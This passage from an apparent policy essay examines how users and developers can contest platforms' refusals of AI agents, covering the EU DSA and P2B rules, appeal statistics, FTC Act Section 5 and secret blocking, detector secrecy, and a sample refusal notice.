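| A social network deletes a post that an agent wrote for its user | Yes, because the user provided the post |
| A social network closes an account because an agent used it | Probably, if the network objects to the posts; unclear if it objects only to automation |
| A marketplace stops an agent from placing an order | Doubtful, because a person could have placed the same order |
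| A marketplace stops an agent from reading listings | Probably not, because the user has provided nothing that the marketplace objects to |
| A shop that sells only its own goods blocks an agent | No, because selling goods isn't a hosting service |

A user could argue for a broader reading, because an order is information and the owner's terms may forbid orders from software. One of the outside bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, already accepts disputes about suspended accounts, most of which were suspended for alleged breaches of platforms' account policies. But it reviews a suspension by asking the platform for the last post that broke the rules, and an account closed for using an agent may have no such post.

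Even on a broad reading, the owner must give a user reasons only if it has the user's contact details, so a user whose agent browses without logging in would get none.

Businesses that sell to consumers through a platform have further rights under Regulation 2019/1150. A marketplace that suspends a seller has to give reasons, and it usually has to give 30 days' notice before ending its service to that seller altogether. A seller who loses an account for using a pricing agent could rely on these rights, but the agent's developer couldn't unless it also sold goods or services there.

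The P2B Regulation may be repealed as part of a package meant to simplify EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The EU institutions were still negotiating the package in October 2026 (BILL, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). A paper on the Dutch government's publications site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, warns that if the regulation is repealed, sellers would lose advance notice of new terms and the right to leave because of them. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, adds that the Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from the regulation, so legislators would have to renegotiate that Act first.

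### Whether appeals change decisions

Most of the evidence on whether complaints work comes from social media. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for platforms' internal appeals and early figures for outside dispute-settlement bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five outside bodies, including Berlin-based User Rights, where Eder and Russo work.

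| Who reviewed the decision | Number | Share that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves, over two years | 165 million appeals | 30% |
| Outside bodies, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | About 2,900 decisions | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts only | Fewer than 150 decisions | 35% |
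| User Rights, 2025, where it reviewed the substance | Not given | 72.1% |

Internal appeals have changed almost 50 million decisions, by the Commission's count. But these percentages don't show how often platforms make mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win. Suppose an owner refuses a million agents, 10,000 users appeal and 3,000 succeed. The reversal rate is 30%, but the owner has admitted mistakes in only 0.3% of its refusals. The 990,000 refusals that nobody appealed might include few mistakes or many, particularly if most users never found out about the refusals.

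Some of the higher figures also reflect missing evidence more than bad decisions. Appeals Centre Europe decided about 88% of its cases for the user, but most of those were default rulings, made because the platform hadn't sent the content within 30 days. More than 5,000 people brought eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and the centre could properly review fewer than 3% of those disputes. Evidence would probably be even scarcer in disputes about agents, because an owner would have to hand over its traffic records and perhaps explain its detector.

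Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either. According to User Rights' figures, TikTok acted in line with the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Fewer than 7% of people who complained about a Meta platform got what they wanted.

Outside appeals are slow too. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days, which may be acceptable for someone trying to recover an account but is too long for someone who needs a water filter by Friday. A shop's own staff would have to correct mistakes that need a quick fix. Outside bodies could concentrate on closed accounts and bans that affect a whole product.

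US federal law lets people dispute errors in their credit reports and requires the credit bureau to investigate, but Van Loo cites research that found the reports still "riddled with inaccuracies". Van Loo attributes this to the small penalties for careless investigations, and would therefore let people sue platforms that ignore the required procedures and have a regulator check samples of the platforms' records.

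### Secret blocking under the FTC Act

The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA's duty to give reasons. Pattison and colleagues argue that the FTC could act against some secret blocking under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive or unfair business practices.

A practice is deceptive if a company says or leaves out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. If a news site sold subscriptions with the promise "read it any way you like" but secretly sent subscribers' agents half-empty pages, someone who subscribed in order to use an agent would have a good complaint. A complaint against Amazon would be harder to make, because its published terms set conditions for agents and say that it can exclude them.

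A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An owner's argument that users can avoid the harm by doing the task themselves is good if they know about the block, but weak if the site makes the agent look faulty. Small losses can count as substantial when enough people suffer them. If a secret block wasted $3 worth of time for each of 100,000 subscribers, the total would be $300,000. Pattison and colleagues exempt restrictions that have a legitimate justification, such as security.

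The argument that undisclosed blocking is deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act is plausible, but it wouldn't get many agents admitted. An owner could answer it by clearly announcing that it blocks agents. Users can't sue under Section 5 themselves, so they would depend on the FTC to act. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that the FTC could create a general right of access by regulation, since appeals courts struck down two of its major rules in 2025.

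### Keeping the detector secret

Owners object that explaining their decisions would help abusers, and some explanations would. A fraudster who learned exactly which signals a detector uses, for example, could try to avoid them. But a user who wants to contest a refusal mainly needs to know which rule the owner applied and what the owner thinks the user or agent did.

Some other businesses already have to explain their decisions. An American lender that rejects an application must give its main reasons, such as too much existing debt, but doesn't have to publish its scoring formula. Airlines must give a written explanation to passengers they refuse to board. Van Loo would relax the duty to share information in cases of harassment and expects platforms to resist disclosing trade secrets.

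An abuser who receives a notice learns that the detector worked, even if the notice reveals nothing about how. An owner that suspects fraud could therefore reasonably delay the notice for a day or two, as long as it records why. If the agent signs its requests or uses an established account, the owner usually has less reason to wait. Prompt explanations for those agents would give developers another reason to identify their agents.

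Some cases will depend on whether the detector was right, for example when a person insists that no software was involved. An outside reviewer could examine the detector's evidence in confidence. The user would have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than trusting the owner alone.

### A model refusal notice

Suppose a marketplace admits shopping agents but requires a person to confirm each order. When it refuses an order, it could send the account holder this notice:

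> At 14:10 on 3 December, we refused an order from your account for one water filter at $27.50. We have not charged you. We believe that software placed the order. Rule 6 of our agent rules requires the account holder to confirm every order that an agent places, and we received no confirmation. An automated system made this decision, and no employee has checked it. The refusal affects only this order. Your account remains open, and your agent may still search our store. You can still buy the filter by confirming the order in your account by 5 December. If you placed the order yourself, or if you use assistive technology, you can reply to this message. An employee will answer within one working day and can reverse the decision. If you disagree with the answer, you can take your case to the independent reviewer named in our agent rules. We have sent the agent the rule number and the reference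 for this decision, 48213. If we could identify the agent's developer, we have sent them the same information, without your name or the details of your order.

The notice doesn't include the signals the detector used, its score or the threshold for a refusal. The user can still contest the decision, because they know whether they placed the order themselves. The developer learns that its agent needs a confirmation step.

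The marketplace should send the notice and wait for a reply before suspending the whole account, unless waiting would put somebody's money or data at risk. If it blocks every copy of the agent, it should send the developer a fuller notice that says what the developer must change and who will check the change.

A notice under eBay's current rule would be less useful to the user, because confirming the order wouldn't make it acceptable. An appeal could correct a mistake about whether an agent placed the order, but it wouldn't help the developer unless eBay also explained how to get permission.
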